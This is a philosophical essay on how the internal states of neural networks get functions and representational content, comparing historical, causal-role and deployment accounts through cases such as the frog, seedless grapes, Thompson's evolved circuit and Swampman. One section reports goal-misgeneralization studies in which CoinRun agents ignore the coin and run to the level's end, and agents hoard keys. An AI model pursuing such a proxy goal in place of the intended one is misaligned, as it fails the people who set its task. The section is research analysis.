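Another question is whether a part keeps its function once training stops changing it. At w = 3, the slope of the loss is 0, so gradient descent doesn't change the weight. If something pushed the weight to 3.1, the next step would bring it back to 3.08. Natural selection maintains traits in a similar way, by removing harmful mutations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Schwartz proposes that in periods with no variation at all, a trait that was once selected keeps its function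 for as long as it remains useful.

In a 2026 post for The Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that when a model is fine-tuned, states which help it give true answers "persist through this further training" because of the information they carry. If fine-tuning would have corrected any drift in the weights behind such a state, it is reasonable to say that fine-tuning maintained the state. But engineers sometimes freeze most of a model's weights and fine-tune only a few. A state that depends only on frozen weights would have persisted whatever it did, so fine-tuning did not select it. It could still have a function from earlier training, but then the standard of factual accuracy would not have given it that function.

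### From weights to activations

If selection acts on weights, it is not obvious how short-lived activations get functions. Yet Goldstein and Levinstein themselves hold that activations refer to objects in the world, while weights encode what the model has learned.

In biology, too, the genotype is passed on but the function belongs to the organ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Karen Neander's definition, on which an organ's function is to do whatever organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the organ. By analogy, training keeps weights because of the effects of the activations they produce, and the function belongs to the activations.

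The analogy is good because activations enter directly into the calculation. In the dog example, each picture contributes −0.1 × 2(y − t)h to the change in a unit's output weight, where y is the network's output, t is the right answer and h is the unit's activation. If the activation is 0, the picture does not change the weight. So the weight from the dog unit ends up at about 1 because of how the unit's activations affected the output on earlier pictures.

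This covers activations of a type that occurred in training, but a new input may produce a pattern that has never occurred, just as a chameleon's skin may produce a new pattern when the animal sits on something new. Millikan's derived functions suit this case. If training selected a mechanism for producing patterns that vary with what is in the picture, a new pattern has the derived function of corresponding to what is in the new picture. If it doesn't correspond, it misrepresents the picture.

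Both replies assume that we can sort activations into types. The activation pattern for a new picture of a dog will differ at least slightly from every earlier pattern, so we have to say what makes it the same type as some of them. It might fall in the same cluster, or extend equally far along the same direction. Training history doesn't always decide between these criteria, because one series of weight changes can produce both the cluster and the direction.

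*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also uses teleosemantics to explain how a state can predicate something, that is, attribute a property to a thing. An activation that merely varies with dogs does not do this, because nothing yet makes it about one particular dog. For a theory based on training, the question would be whether training selected some way of connecting the activation to a particular thing in the picture or text.

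### Whether training carries people's intentions with it

People choose the training objective, collect the data and often rate the answers, so a critic could say that the functions a network gets from training still come indirectly from people's intentions. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the Brains Blog post. Engineers also tune the controllers in ordinary machinery until they behave well, and in both cases a person judges what counts as success.

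Selective breeding shows that selection can be real even when people set the standard. A breeder who wants fast greyhounds may know nothing about muscle fibres, but certain fibres become common in the breed because they make dogs fast. The breeder's aim explains why speed mattered, but explaining which fibres spread requires the history of selection. Similarly, engineers may choose a training objective without intending anything about a particular unit or direction. This is also an answer to Hurshman's argument, because a part can get a function from training even if no engineer has any belief about it.

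Training can also proceed without the intention that normally lies behind it. Suppose an engineer means to train a network to recognise birds but loads a folder of aeroplane pictures labelled as aeroplanes. Gradient descent works the same way whatever the engineer meant, and the states that last will be ones that help to recognise aeroplanes. The objective and data actually used determine which states are selected, even when they differ from what people wanted.

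Unlike most historical accounts, Butlin's treats the maker's intention as part of the history, because he defines an artefact's proper function as the intended performance that guided its making or modification. He differs from supporters of deployment functions mainly in counting only purposes that shaped the system, while they also count purposes that people adopt later. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for a history of design as well as one of learning. They note that AI systems undergo selection at least as much as other artefacts do, through their makers' many choices, but their main arguments depend on what learning does to internal states.

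If designers' intentions do help fix function, a general theory of content still has to explain those intentions in some other way, as Millikan tries to. But Coelho Mollo and Millière only want to show that a network's states can have content that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The history behind that content can include people, as the history behind a child's idea of uranium includes teachers.

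The accounts also differ in which contents they allow. If designers' intentions fixed a state's content directly, the content would have to be something a designer could think of. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that networks' unusual training histories may give them partly or wholly "alien" contents, which track features of the world that help with prediction but match no human concept. Deployment functions also allow alien contents in principle, since they don't require anyone to know what a part contributes. But on the historical account, such a content would not change when a customer found a new use for the model.

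### Present use and past selection

Iwan Williams objects to the historical view in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, arguing that nobody has properly justified borrowing its notion of function from biology. Researchers who study the insides of models have "largely ahistorical" concerns, and the role that training stabilised for a component may differ from what the component contributes now.

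Much of this is a fair description of the research. Someone who patches activations in GPT-2 works with the finished weights and may know little about the training data. If two networks had the same weights but different training histories, every intervention would have the same effect on both.

However, a theory of what functions are need not describe how researchers discover them. William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood, without knowing anything about natural selection. Pumping blood may still be the heart's function because of selection. Similarly, researchers could discover what a direction does by intervening on the network, and that could be its function because of training.

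Training history is also useful in practice. When a model fails on rare words or unusual photographs, researchers often look for the reason in its training data, because a state shaped by one range of inputs may not work on another. Merullo and colleagues used training data to explain the form of a model's vehicles, finding that word pairings common in the training text tend to have a linear form.

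Williams can accept both points. Harvey's case shows that researchers can discover a function without knowing its history, but not that the history makes it a function. Training data can also explain why a state responds as it does without setting the standard by which its responses count as mistakes. If a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, its staff will call a summary wrong when it misleads a doctor, even if training rewarded exactly that kind of text. To explain the error, they need to know what the model's states now do and what a good summary requires. A theory based on training has to show that their explanation would also miss something if it ignored what the states were selected for.

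## Accounts of function that need neither intentions nor a history

Some philosophers think a part's function depends only on what it does, or would do if things were slightly different, and not on its history or anyone's intentions. On this view, even something with no maker and no past, such as an accidental duplicate of a working network, would have functions.

A small image classifier will help to compare these accounts. It labels a picture "animal" when the activation of one hidden unit is above 0.5, and "not an animal" otherwise. The unit has two inputs. The first is 1 when the picture shows fine strands, such as hairs, and the second is 1 when it shows a regular weave. Their weights are 1 and −1, and the unit replaces negative totals with zero. Then a memory fault flips the bit that stores the second weight's sign, so −1 becomes 1.

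| Picture | Strands, weave | Activation before the fault | Activation after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carpet | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bedsheet | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plate | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier now labels carpets and bedsheets as animals. The accounts disagree about whether the unit is malfunctioning and why.

### Causal roles

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that functions in science explain how a larger system is able to do what it does. Philosophers had thought that a part's function explains why the part is there, but Cummins accepted this only for artefacts, where saying what a sundial's pointer does can reveal why somebody put it there. An assembly line, for example, can make its product because each worker does a simpler task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker can do many other things, but their function on the line is the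 task we cite to explain how the line can make its product.

More exactly, a part has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of a system's capacity to do G, if and only if the part can do F in that system and the analysis adequately explains the capacity to do G partly by citing the part's ability to do F.

One worry is that this account counts too many effects as functions. The heart's thumping helps to explain the noise of the whole circulatory system, so making noise seems to qualify as one of the heart's functions. Cummins replied that such an analysis has little point, because what the heart does is so similar to what the whole system does. An analysis explains more when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when the parts are organised in a complex way. Networks fit this description well, since they recognise animals by means of weighted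 sums. But Cummins admitted that this is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between functions and other effects.

Before the fault, the unit's function is to separate fur from woven things, because this explains how the classifier recognises animals. After the fault, the unit can no longer do this, so it has lost the function, just as a heart with a hole in it does on Cummins's account. The faulty classifier also has a new capacity to label carpets as animals. The unit's response to weaves helps to explain this capacity, so the unit is working perfectly relative to it.

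The standard objection to causal-role functions is that they provide no norm. Cummins knew that people sometimes say a thing has a function it cannot perform, because its designer meant it to perform that function, but he set such talk aside as irrelevant to most science. Neander (2017) disagreed, arguing in *Functional analysis and the species design* that explanations of how bodies and brains operate use a notion of "normal-proper" function different from the one Cummins defined. She accepted that such functions may have no causal power of their own, but thought they could still be important to these explanations.

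Cummins's best reply is that whether something "can" do F depends on the conditions. A failing heart cannot pump efficiently on its own, but it may be able to with medication. Similarly, the faulty unit can separate fur from carpet if someone restores the sign of its weight. It therefore keeps an ability that explains how the classifier could recognise animals under the same condition. We can call the unit faulty because it needs something that it would not normally need.

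This makes room for malfunction, but we still have to say what is normal. We could look at other copies of the classifier, but if they all ran on the same defective chip, the fault would count as normal. We could appeal to training, or to people's purposes, as we do with deployment functions, but then the norm would come from something other than causal roles. The reply also needs a limit on the extra conditions. If we may reset one weight, we need a reason not to reset a thousand, because with enough resetting almost any unit could detect fur or tumours.

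### What a part would contribute

Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, defines functions in terms of what would happen in other possible situations, partly because the historical account seems circular. That account appeals to what earlier hearts did, so it needs a criterion for what counts as a heart. If the criterion is having the function of pumping blood, the account assumes what it was supposed to explain. (Sorting activation patterns into types raised a related difficulty for the view that training fixes function.) Nanay avoids the circularity by considering only the individual thing.

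On this account, a part of an organism has the function of doing F if doing F would contribute to the organism's fitness. To make this precise, we compare possible situations, other than the actual one, in which the part does F. At least one in which this contributes to fitness must be fairly similar to the actual situation, and more similar to it than any in which it does not. The requirement that the situation be fairly similar rules out fanciful functions. Wiggling your ears would help you survive if it killed every approaching predator, but the situations in which it does so are too different from the actual one to count. Nanay adds that how similar a situation must be depends on what we are trying to explain.

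On Nanay's theory, a state represents something if carrying information about it would contribute to fitness. Nanay offers this theory only for states that directly guide action, such as those that register a cup's position, size and weight as someone reaches for it. Applying it to classifiers would therefore extend it, and classifiers have no fitness. But according to Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, Nanay proposed a parallel rule for artefacts in 2010, which replaces fitness with the users' goals.

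If the faulty unit separated fur from carpet, the classifier would give better labels, which is what its users want. Only one bit would have to be different for the unit to do this. So the unit still has the function of separating fur from carpet and is failing to perform it. This is the natural verdict, and we can reach it without mentioning the unit's past.

However, too many units may count as malfunctioning on Nanay's account. In the damaged network for comparing shapes and faces, changing one weight would make the idle fourth unit useful, so on this account the unit seems to have a function that it has never performed. That may be acceptable, but a little more training would slightly improve most networks. If a situation in which the engineers trained for another hour is similar enough to the actual one, nearly every unit in nearly every network is malfunctioning. Nanay could reply that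 this situation is irrelevant to someone looking for a hardware fault. Whether a unit is malfunctioning would then depend partly on what we are trying to explain.

Another objection is that the account still depends on intentions because it appeals to users' goals. This seems right for artefacts. If nobody wanted to sort pictures of animals from other pictures, the unit would have no function on this account. But users only need to want something from the whole classifier, so Hurshman's argument about opaque networks does not apply.

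Capraru describes an idea from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, that defines goals without mentioning anyone's mind. A homing missile can reach its target from many starting points, and it corrects its course if something knocks it aside. On this idea, the missile's goal is the state it tends to reach by making such adjustments. Capraru doesn't think tending towards a state is enough to give a system a purpose, and uses the idea only as one part of a historical theory.

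It would not help much with the classifier anyway, because a classifier with fixed weights does not adjust to anything. A flipped digit stays flipped, and the classifier keeps giving the wrong labels. A larger system might correct the fault. Some computer memory, for example, automatically restores flipped digits, but it restores whatever the engineers stored, whether or not that produces good labels. The engineers might also notice the mislabelled carpets and reload the weights. They would do so because they want the classifier to recognise animals, so the only goal that concerns animals is theirs.

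### What learning would correct

A network that is still learning corrects some of its own errors. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, bases content on this kind of correction. He is responding to a dilemma for Dretske. If a state represents only what it was perfectly correlated with during learning, a learner can make no mistakes while it is learning, which is unrealistic. But if a weaker correlation is enough, the state has too many candidates for what it represents. One state in a bird's brain may be correlated to some degree with houseflies, prey and small dark specks.

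On Buckner's forward-looking account, therefore, a state's content is whatever property error-correcting learning would probably make it better at indicating, "if it is revised at all". Suppose an animal takes a plastic decoy for a duck. It expects quacking and hears none, so it gives more weight to quacking in future. The animal only has to compare what it predicted with what it then perceived, without knowing that its state is coming to indicate ducks more reliably.

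The learner must be able to detect its own errors in this way. Buckner sets aside networks that learn from labels, because whoever supplies the labels determines which answers are right, and that is what a theory of content should explain. This excludes most ordinary image classifiers, so the example has to change. Suppose the same unit belongs to a network that processes video and predicts whether the thing in view is about to move, as animals usually are and carpets are not. An activation of 1 predicts movement and 0 predicts stillness.

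After the fault, the unit's activation for a carpet is 2, and the next frame shows that it should have been 0. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, the next step of gradient descent moves the faulty weight from 1 to 0.6. If the other weight stays the same, further carpets move the faulty weight back towards −1. Learning would correct the response to carpets, so on Buckner's theory that response is a misrepresentation.

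The theory also allows for errors when nothing is broken. A toy dog has fur but does not move. If the network could distinguish toys from animals and encountered enough toys, learning would probably stop the unit from responding to them. In that case, the unit's content was "animal" all along, and it was already misrepresenting toys before the fault.

A faulty learning process might reverse every step, so that training increases the error. The unit would then respond more and more strongly to carpets, but it would be odd to conclude that it represents them. Buckner's definition excludes this case by requiring the learning to be "properly functioning". But that requirement relies on a standard for what the learning is supposed to do, which the theory has to get from somewhere else. So the theory explains the content of a state better than it explains where functions come from.

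Freezing the weights causes a different problem. The words "if it is revised at all" suggest that a state can have content even if no further learning happens, so long as we can say what learning would do. But what learning would do to a frozen network depends on which training we have in mind. Engineers could resume the original training or fine-tune the network to recognise household fabrics. Fine-tuning would favour the unit's response to weaves, and its response to carpets would no longer be a mistake. The original training seems the better choice, but if we choose it because it produced the network, we are relying on history again.

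We could say instead that only systems that are still learning have this kind of content. Then a network's states would lose their content when engineers froze its weights, even if its activations on every input stayed the same. Buckner's main reason for looking ahead is that what a state indicates keeps changing as an animal learns. That reason is weaker for a frozen network, where what a state indicates no longer changes. This limits how far the theory applies but does not refute it, because Buckner developed it mainly for animals, which go on learning.

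### Choosing the purpose that tells us most

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever consider what kind of purpose could make a state of an AI system attribute a property to something. They list three options without choosing one: what the designers intended, what promotes the system's own survival (or its equivalent), and the purpose of the humans and the system taken together.

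If the designers determine its purpose, the faulty classifier is malfunctioning, because they wanted it to label animals. It is probably also malfunctioning if its purpose is to do what helps it survive, since people tend to stop using a classifier that calls carpets animals. But if customers liked a certain kind of mistake, making that mistake would help the classifier survive. If we consider the humans and machine together, whether anything is malfunctioning depends on what the humans do. If an operator learned to check every picture of a carpet by hand, the pair might sort pictures as well as before, and it would be less clear that anything in the combined system was failing at its purpose.

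Cappelen and Dever would choose between the options by asking which would give interpreters the most knowledge. They adapt this principle from Timothy Williamson, who imagines a man who thinks he can read people's characters from their faces. The man looks at Bea and forms three beliefs about "her" character, all of which are false of Bea but happen to be true of a stranger in New Zealand. "She" still refers to Bea. Williamson explains that the man can get knowledge about the person he sees, whereas his beliefs would be true of the stranger only by luck. Williamson's principle favours interpretations that give the most knowledge to the person being interpreted, while Cappelen and Dever favour those that give the most to us when we interpret an AI system.

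This seems to threaten the idea that the classifier is faulty. After the fault, the label "animal" is a poor guide to animals but a perfect guide to whether a picture contains strands or a weave. If we read it that way, we learn something true from every label. Cappelen and Dever say something similar about a program that predicts which loans people will fail to repay. After its programmers retrain it to avoid costly losses, it makes more mistakes about which loans will fail. Cappelen and Dever suggest that it now detects costly failures, so it isn't really making more mistakes. But those programmers had changed what they wanted, whereas nobody wanted the classifier to start detecting weaves.

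A better defence is that we should use the principle to choose a general theory of content, not to reinterpret each output separately. If we reinterpreted every broken device so that its outputs were true, we would never learn that any of them was broken. If we treat the classifier as a failed animal detector, we know what to repair.

But *Making AI Intelligible* lets interpreters' interests determine the answer in some individual cases. Suppose a program that forecasts the American economy comes to rely mainly on data from California. Whether its forecasts are about the whole country or only California may depend on whether we care more about precise or general knowledge.

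On this approach, we assign the unit a standard and then find out whether the unit meets it. The standard depends on which purpose we treat as relevant, and that choice depends on our interests. If we choose the designers' intentions, it is a matter of fact whether the designers wanted to label animals, and our interests cannot change that, but another choice could give the unit a different function. This approach may be enough for someone who only wants to know what to learn from the classifier's labels. It is less satisfying if the function is also supposed to help explain why the unit responds as it does, because training and the designers' aims helped produce the unit's weights, but what interpreters could now learn from the unit did not.

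## Cases in which intention, training and use give different functions

The views of function agree that a kettle's function is to boil water. Its makers meant it to boil water, people kept buying earlier kettles because they boiled water, and its owner uses it to boil water. The views can differ when people's intentions, the history of selection and the present use don't match. Biology and older technology provide such cases, and their histories are often easier to describe than a network's.

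### The frog

A frog flicks its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. In a pond this is often a fly, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. Does the signal in its visual system then misrepresent the pellet?

Nobody designed the frog, so designers' intentions cannot fix the function of its signal. Natural selection seems to give the signal too many functions. In ancestral frogs, it responded to small, dark, moving things. This helped the frogs catch them, the catch fed the frogs, and well-fed frogs left more offspring. Each step helps to explain why frogs still have the signal. Fodor raised a related problem by imagining a pond where every fly is small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. In that pond, selection for detecting flies is equally selection for detecting small, dark, moving things. The problem of choosing among the steps would remain even if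 many of those things were inedible specks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several answers:

| Philosopher | What the frog's signal represents | Is the response to the pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Yes |
| Martínez | A fly | Yes |
| Bergman | Nothing more definite than these options | No definite answer |

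Millikan considers the consumer of the signal, the tongue-moving mechanism, which in the past fed frogs only when the signal coincided with food. Neander considers the visual system that produces the signal. This system has never been sensitive to whether a thing is nutritious, so selection cannot have favoured it for that sensitivity. Her account still allows for errors, because a frog with a certain kind of brain damage will snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. Bergman thinks the indeterminacy is as harmless as ordinary vagueness, and that it explains why philosophers keep disagreeing about the frog.

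On accounts that base function on present circumstances, the function of the frog's signal depends on where the frog lives. Suppose a keeper gives the frog a worm whenever it snaps at a lead pellet. Registering pellets now helps the frog survive, so on Nanay's account that could be one of the signal's functions. On Millikan's account, the signal still represents food, so producing it in response to a pellet is an error.

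### Seedless grapes

Breeding adds human purposes to an evolved organism. The sweet flesh of a wild grape attracts animals, which eat the fruit and scatter the seeds. A seedless grape has no seeds to scatter, so it can't do what wild grapes were selected for, but it is what growers wanted. Sperber (2007) holds in *Seedless Grapes* that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artefactual functions at the same time. We don't have to choose between these functions, because a grape that can't grow a vine from seed can still be good to eat.

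A selection theorist can accept much of this without appealing directly to intentions. Some versions of the theory count only recent selection, so a penguin's flippers are not for flying, although its ancestors' wings were. In the recent history of seedless grapes, growers propagated the vines whose fruit people liked. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, applies Millikan's kind of account to artefacts in general, and denies that their functions come from makers' intentions or current uses. Bred organisms make this extension look natural, since it is hard to say when a rose or a vine stopped being a product of nature.

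### Functions that nothing has ever performed

Like amulets against illness, feng shui mirrors have what Preston calls phantom functions. People hang them to deflect a kind of energy called qi, although no mirror can do so. A more ordinary example of Preston's is the electric bug zapper, which people buy to reduce the number of mosquitoes nearby. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, reports her point that zappers do this badly and might even increase the number.

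Intentions explain these functions as easily as they explain the Aerodrome's, but both are hard to explain by selection. Preston concluded that phantom functions refute the selection theory of artefacts, while Parsons (2019), in *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function*, argues that the theory can account for them. One possible defence is that the mirrors' function is something they actually did, such as reassuring their owners. An anthropologist could reasonably say this, but it implies that the owners are wrong about what their mirrors are for. Another defence is that people copied the mirrors because they believed that earlier ones deflected qi. This gives the expected function, but explains it mainly by the belief rather than by selection. In a related objection, Holm (2017) argues in *The Problem of Phantom Functions* that a criterion Preston later proposed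 to admit phantom functions cannot explain why an artefact is *supposed* to do anything.

Networks can have phantom functions too. Suppose a company sells a network for predicting lottery numbers. If the draws are fair, no state of the network can carry information about the next draw, and training can only have kept states that fit past draws. Like the failed crack detector, the network as a whole has an intended function, but its parts have no deployment functions.

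Intentions can also give a part a phantom function. Suppose engineers build a photo-sorting network with a block of units meant to detect faces, but the network learns another way to sort the photos and training leaves the block disconnected. On the intention view, the block's function is to detect faces, although it has never detected a face. On the other views, it has no such function.

A defender of intentions can reply that this is the right result, because an engineer who inspects the block will say that it doesn't work. That seems fair, but the block's function then doesn't help us explain how the network sorts photos. To explain the network's successes, we need to know what the other units do.

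Artiga tries to combine the views by setting two conditions for a paradigm case of artefact function. The first is that people have reproduced things of that type partly because they had a certain effect. The second is that someone with control over the thing designs, makes or intends to use it for that effect. A kettle meets both conditions. The feng shui mirror meets only the second, so it is at best a marginal case. A totem pole that strengthens a group's identity without anyone intending it to may meet only the first. This account describes our uncertainty about such cases well, but it doesn't tell us which condition matters when we need to decide whether a state is in error.

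### Thompson's evolved circuit

When people design an artefact part by part, the parts' functions usually follow from the plan. Adrian Thompson made an electronic circuit without such a plan. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the circuit, which was meant to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a chip whose cells and connections a computer can reconfigure, and restricted the circuit to a corner of 10 by 10 cells. The circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, so many people thought the task impossible.

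A string of 1,800 bits determined how the 100 cells behaved and connected. Thompson's program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by the difference between the chip's average outputs for the two tones. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by mixing and mutating the bits of parent strings, favoring those with high scores. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the task perfectly. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

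To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as he could at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour. This left 32 cells. Some of them had no path of connections to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit work less well. Fixing one of these degraded the circuit severely, although the cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked throughout the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but became unreliable when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

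The chip's makers intended its cells to act as logic gates. Thompson intended the whole circuit to distinguish the tones, but had no plan for any individual cell. So if intentions must concern a part directly, the cells are for computing logic, and using them in the evolved circuit is a misuse. This describes the chip correctly but is little help in understanding the circuit, which relied on the continuous electrical behaviour that digital designers try to suppress. Deployment functions describe the circuit better, because each of the 32 cells helps with the task Thompson set, just as the minerals in Roman concrete helped it resist the sea.

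The selection view explains this case equally well, and the selection is literal, since the program made, tested and discarded real variants. The program also kept copying bits for cells that did nothing, so surviving the process is not enough for a function. The selection and deployment views differ when the circuit is moved. When Thompson loaded the best configuration onto another part of the chip, its performance fell by about 7%. Suppose that an unconnected cell no longer affects its neighbours in the new place. On the selection view, the cell still has its old function but fails to perform it because conditions have changed, whereas on the deployment view it may have no function there.

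Thompson's scoring rule gave a circuit the same score whether its output was high for the 1 kHz tone or for the 10 kHz tone. At generation 1,100, the best circuit gave a steady high output for the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 2,800 the high output came with the 10 kHz tone. The circuit's history therefore determined which tone a high output indicated, and Thompson had to observe the circuit to find out.

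The selection history also leaves the circuit's function partly open. During its evolution, the circuit received only two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, so it could have been selected for distinguishing those two tones or for distinguishing high tones from low ones. The evolved circuit gave a steady high output for every frequency tested above about 4.5 kHz and a steady low output for those below about 1.6 kHz.

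### The CoinRun agent

A similar ambiguity caused a visible failure in CoinRun, a simple video game designed for testing trained agents. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game, in which the player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward.

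In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often such an agent got the coin anyway on 50,000 new levels. They compared it with a program that randomly moved right, jumped right or moved down to the right, and with two versions of an agent that used their company's own algorithm, ACE. The ACE agent first explored 50 of the altered levels without reward and produced two hypotheses about the goal, roughly "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". One version then pursued the average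 of the two. For the other, a person looked at two pictures and chose the one that showed the right goal.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did only slightly better than a program that could not see the coin, perhaps because it was better at avoiding obstacles. Part of the ACE agents' advantage may come from practising on the altered levels. But the last two rows suggest that intentions can add information missing from the training levels, which did not distinguish the two goals. A person who knew which goal was wanted could pick it with a single choice.

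If the designers' intentions fix the agent's function, its function is to get the coin, and running past the coin is a failure. But Langosco and colleagues wanted to demonstrate this kind of failure, so in another sense the agent did what they hoped. The relevant intention must therefore be about the task they set, not their reason for setting it.

It is less clear what function the agent's training history gives it. Getting the coin and reaching the end always happened together, so training favoured behaviour that did both. A supporter of Millikan's approach can reply that the program gave a reward for touching the coin, and that running to the right was rewarded only because the coin was there. On this view, the agent's function is to get coins, just as the frog's tongue has the function of catching food.

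This is the best reply available to the history view, but it has an odd consequence. A second program could give the reward for reaching the place where the coin always is, whether or not a coin is there. Every picture, action and reward in training would be the same, and so would the final weights. Yet one agent would have the function of getting coins and the other of reaching a place, because of a difference in the code that never affected either network. A supporter can accept this, since the rule the program followed is a real part of the training history. Someone who follows Neander will instead ask what the network was sensitive to, and may conclude that its states represent walls or positions.

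Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues support that conclusion for at least some of the states. Their network had two outputs. The actor chose the moves, while the critic estimated the reward to come and helped to train the actor. The critic's estimate was highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there, but it went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. So the actor's behaviour fits "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "be next to the wall", but neither fits "get the coin".

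Different training levels could have separated these properties. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to get coins anywhere. The history view can therefore use the effects of training to distinguish properties that sometimes occurred separately in that training, but not properties that always occurred together.

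The history view does better with another game from Langosco and colleagues' study. An agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which tests ways to prevent such failures, found the same behaviour. The altered levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably giving keys too much priority. Training in this game did distinguish collecting keys from opening chests, because keys alone never earned a reward. We can therefore say that the function of collecting keys was to open chests, and that hoarding keys does not serve that function.

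If present use fixes function, the CoinRun agent's function depends on who is using it. The agent does well at testing whether levels are passable from left to right, and ignoring the coin is no fault when someone uses it for that, but it is a failure when someone else uses the agent to collect coins.

### A text predictor that answers questions

A change of use can also change the verdict, even when the network and its inputs stay the same. Suppose a developer trains a language model only to predict text, and historians use it to study what people tend to write. One of its states makes the sentence "people use only a tenth of their brains" more probable, because many people have written that, and this helps the historians. If the developer then puts the model behind a website that answers factual questions, the same state contributes to a false answer, although the weights have not changed.

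If deployment fixes function, the model acquired a new function overnight, and what had been a useful response became a fault. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* defends the view that deployment fixes function on the grounds that researchers usually want to explain how a model performs at its current task. A supporter can add that things often change status without changing internally. For example, a coin stops being legal tender on the day a government withdraws it, although the metal is the same.

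A supporter of the history view can reply that the state still tracks what people write, which is what training kept it for, and that the developer has used a good predictor for the wrong job. This explains why the model gives the false answer, and it gives us reason to expect other false answers wherever a misconception is popular. If the developer later fine-tunes the model for accuracy, the supporter will also have to consider that recent selection, which might give the state a new function or eliminate it.

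The model as a whole seems to have both functions at once, as Sperber says grapes do. If the state also has both, then one activation is correct about what people write and incorrect about brains. This position is coherent and perhaps accurate, but anyone who holds it has to say which function they mean whenever they call the state mistaken.

### Swampman and duplicate networks

The hardest case for theories that base function on history is a creature without one. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp happen to collide and form an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, talks as Davidson did, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman did not evolve, nobody made him, and no machine copied him from Davidson. If functions come from selection, his heart does not have the function of pumping blood, and if content depends on such functions,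 his brain states represent nothing. Many people find these conclusions very hard to believe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main replies to the Swampman objection to teleosemantics. Millikan and Neander compare their theories to the discovery that water is H₂O. We can imagine something that looks like water but has another structure, and we would be wrong to call it water. Similarly, they argue, Swampman only seems to have states with content. Papineau says instead that teleosemantics is a claim about the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman is no objection to it.

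Papineau's reply is less useful for networks, because chance can produce real Swampmen when the network is very small. The fur-detecting classifier had weights of 1 and −1. If an engineer sets each weight to 1 or −1 by tossing a coin, each attempt has a one in four chance of producing the working classifier. Such luck is practically impossible for a large language model, but the small case shows what the history view implies. The classifier produced by chance responds to every picture and every intervention exactly as the trained one does, yet its unit has no selected function. If the engineer tests it and keeps it because it works, the classifier as a whole has been selected, at least to some extent, but only after the success we wanted to explain.

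*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Swampman could gain content as his brain corrects his thoughts against what he sees. A network that continues to learn could do the same, but one with frozen weights could not. The post also considers dropping the requirement of a history and counting anything whose structure fits the world well as meaningful. The drawback is that gas particles that happened to spell "1+1=2" would then mean something. A reader replied that the gas has no mechanism for producing or using the message, whereas Swampman has mechanisms for both. The lucky classifier has them too, so this distinction supports the view that it has contents without a history.

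In his 2003 thesis, Shea responded to this kind of objection to his account of clusters, on which a network's contents depend partly on its development. He considered three reasons for attributing contents at all, and argued that two of them support including history and the third is consistent with it. This is a better defence than denying the intuition, because it gives history a role in explanation. But someone who only wants to predict what the lucky classifier will do next can ignore where its weights came from.

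Copying seems to be an easier case. An exact copy of a trained network's weights descends from the original, and usually exists because the original worked. On Millikan's account, it can inherit functions as a baby's heart does. In distillation, by contrast, engineers train a new network (the student) to reproduce the responses of an existing one (the teacher). The student's weights need not descend from the teacher's, and training rewards agreement with the teacher even when the teacher is wrong.

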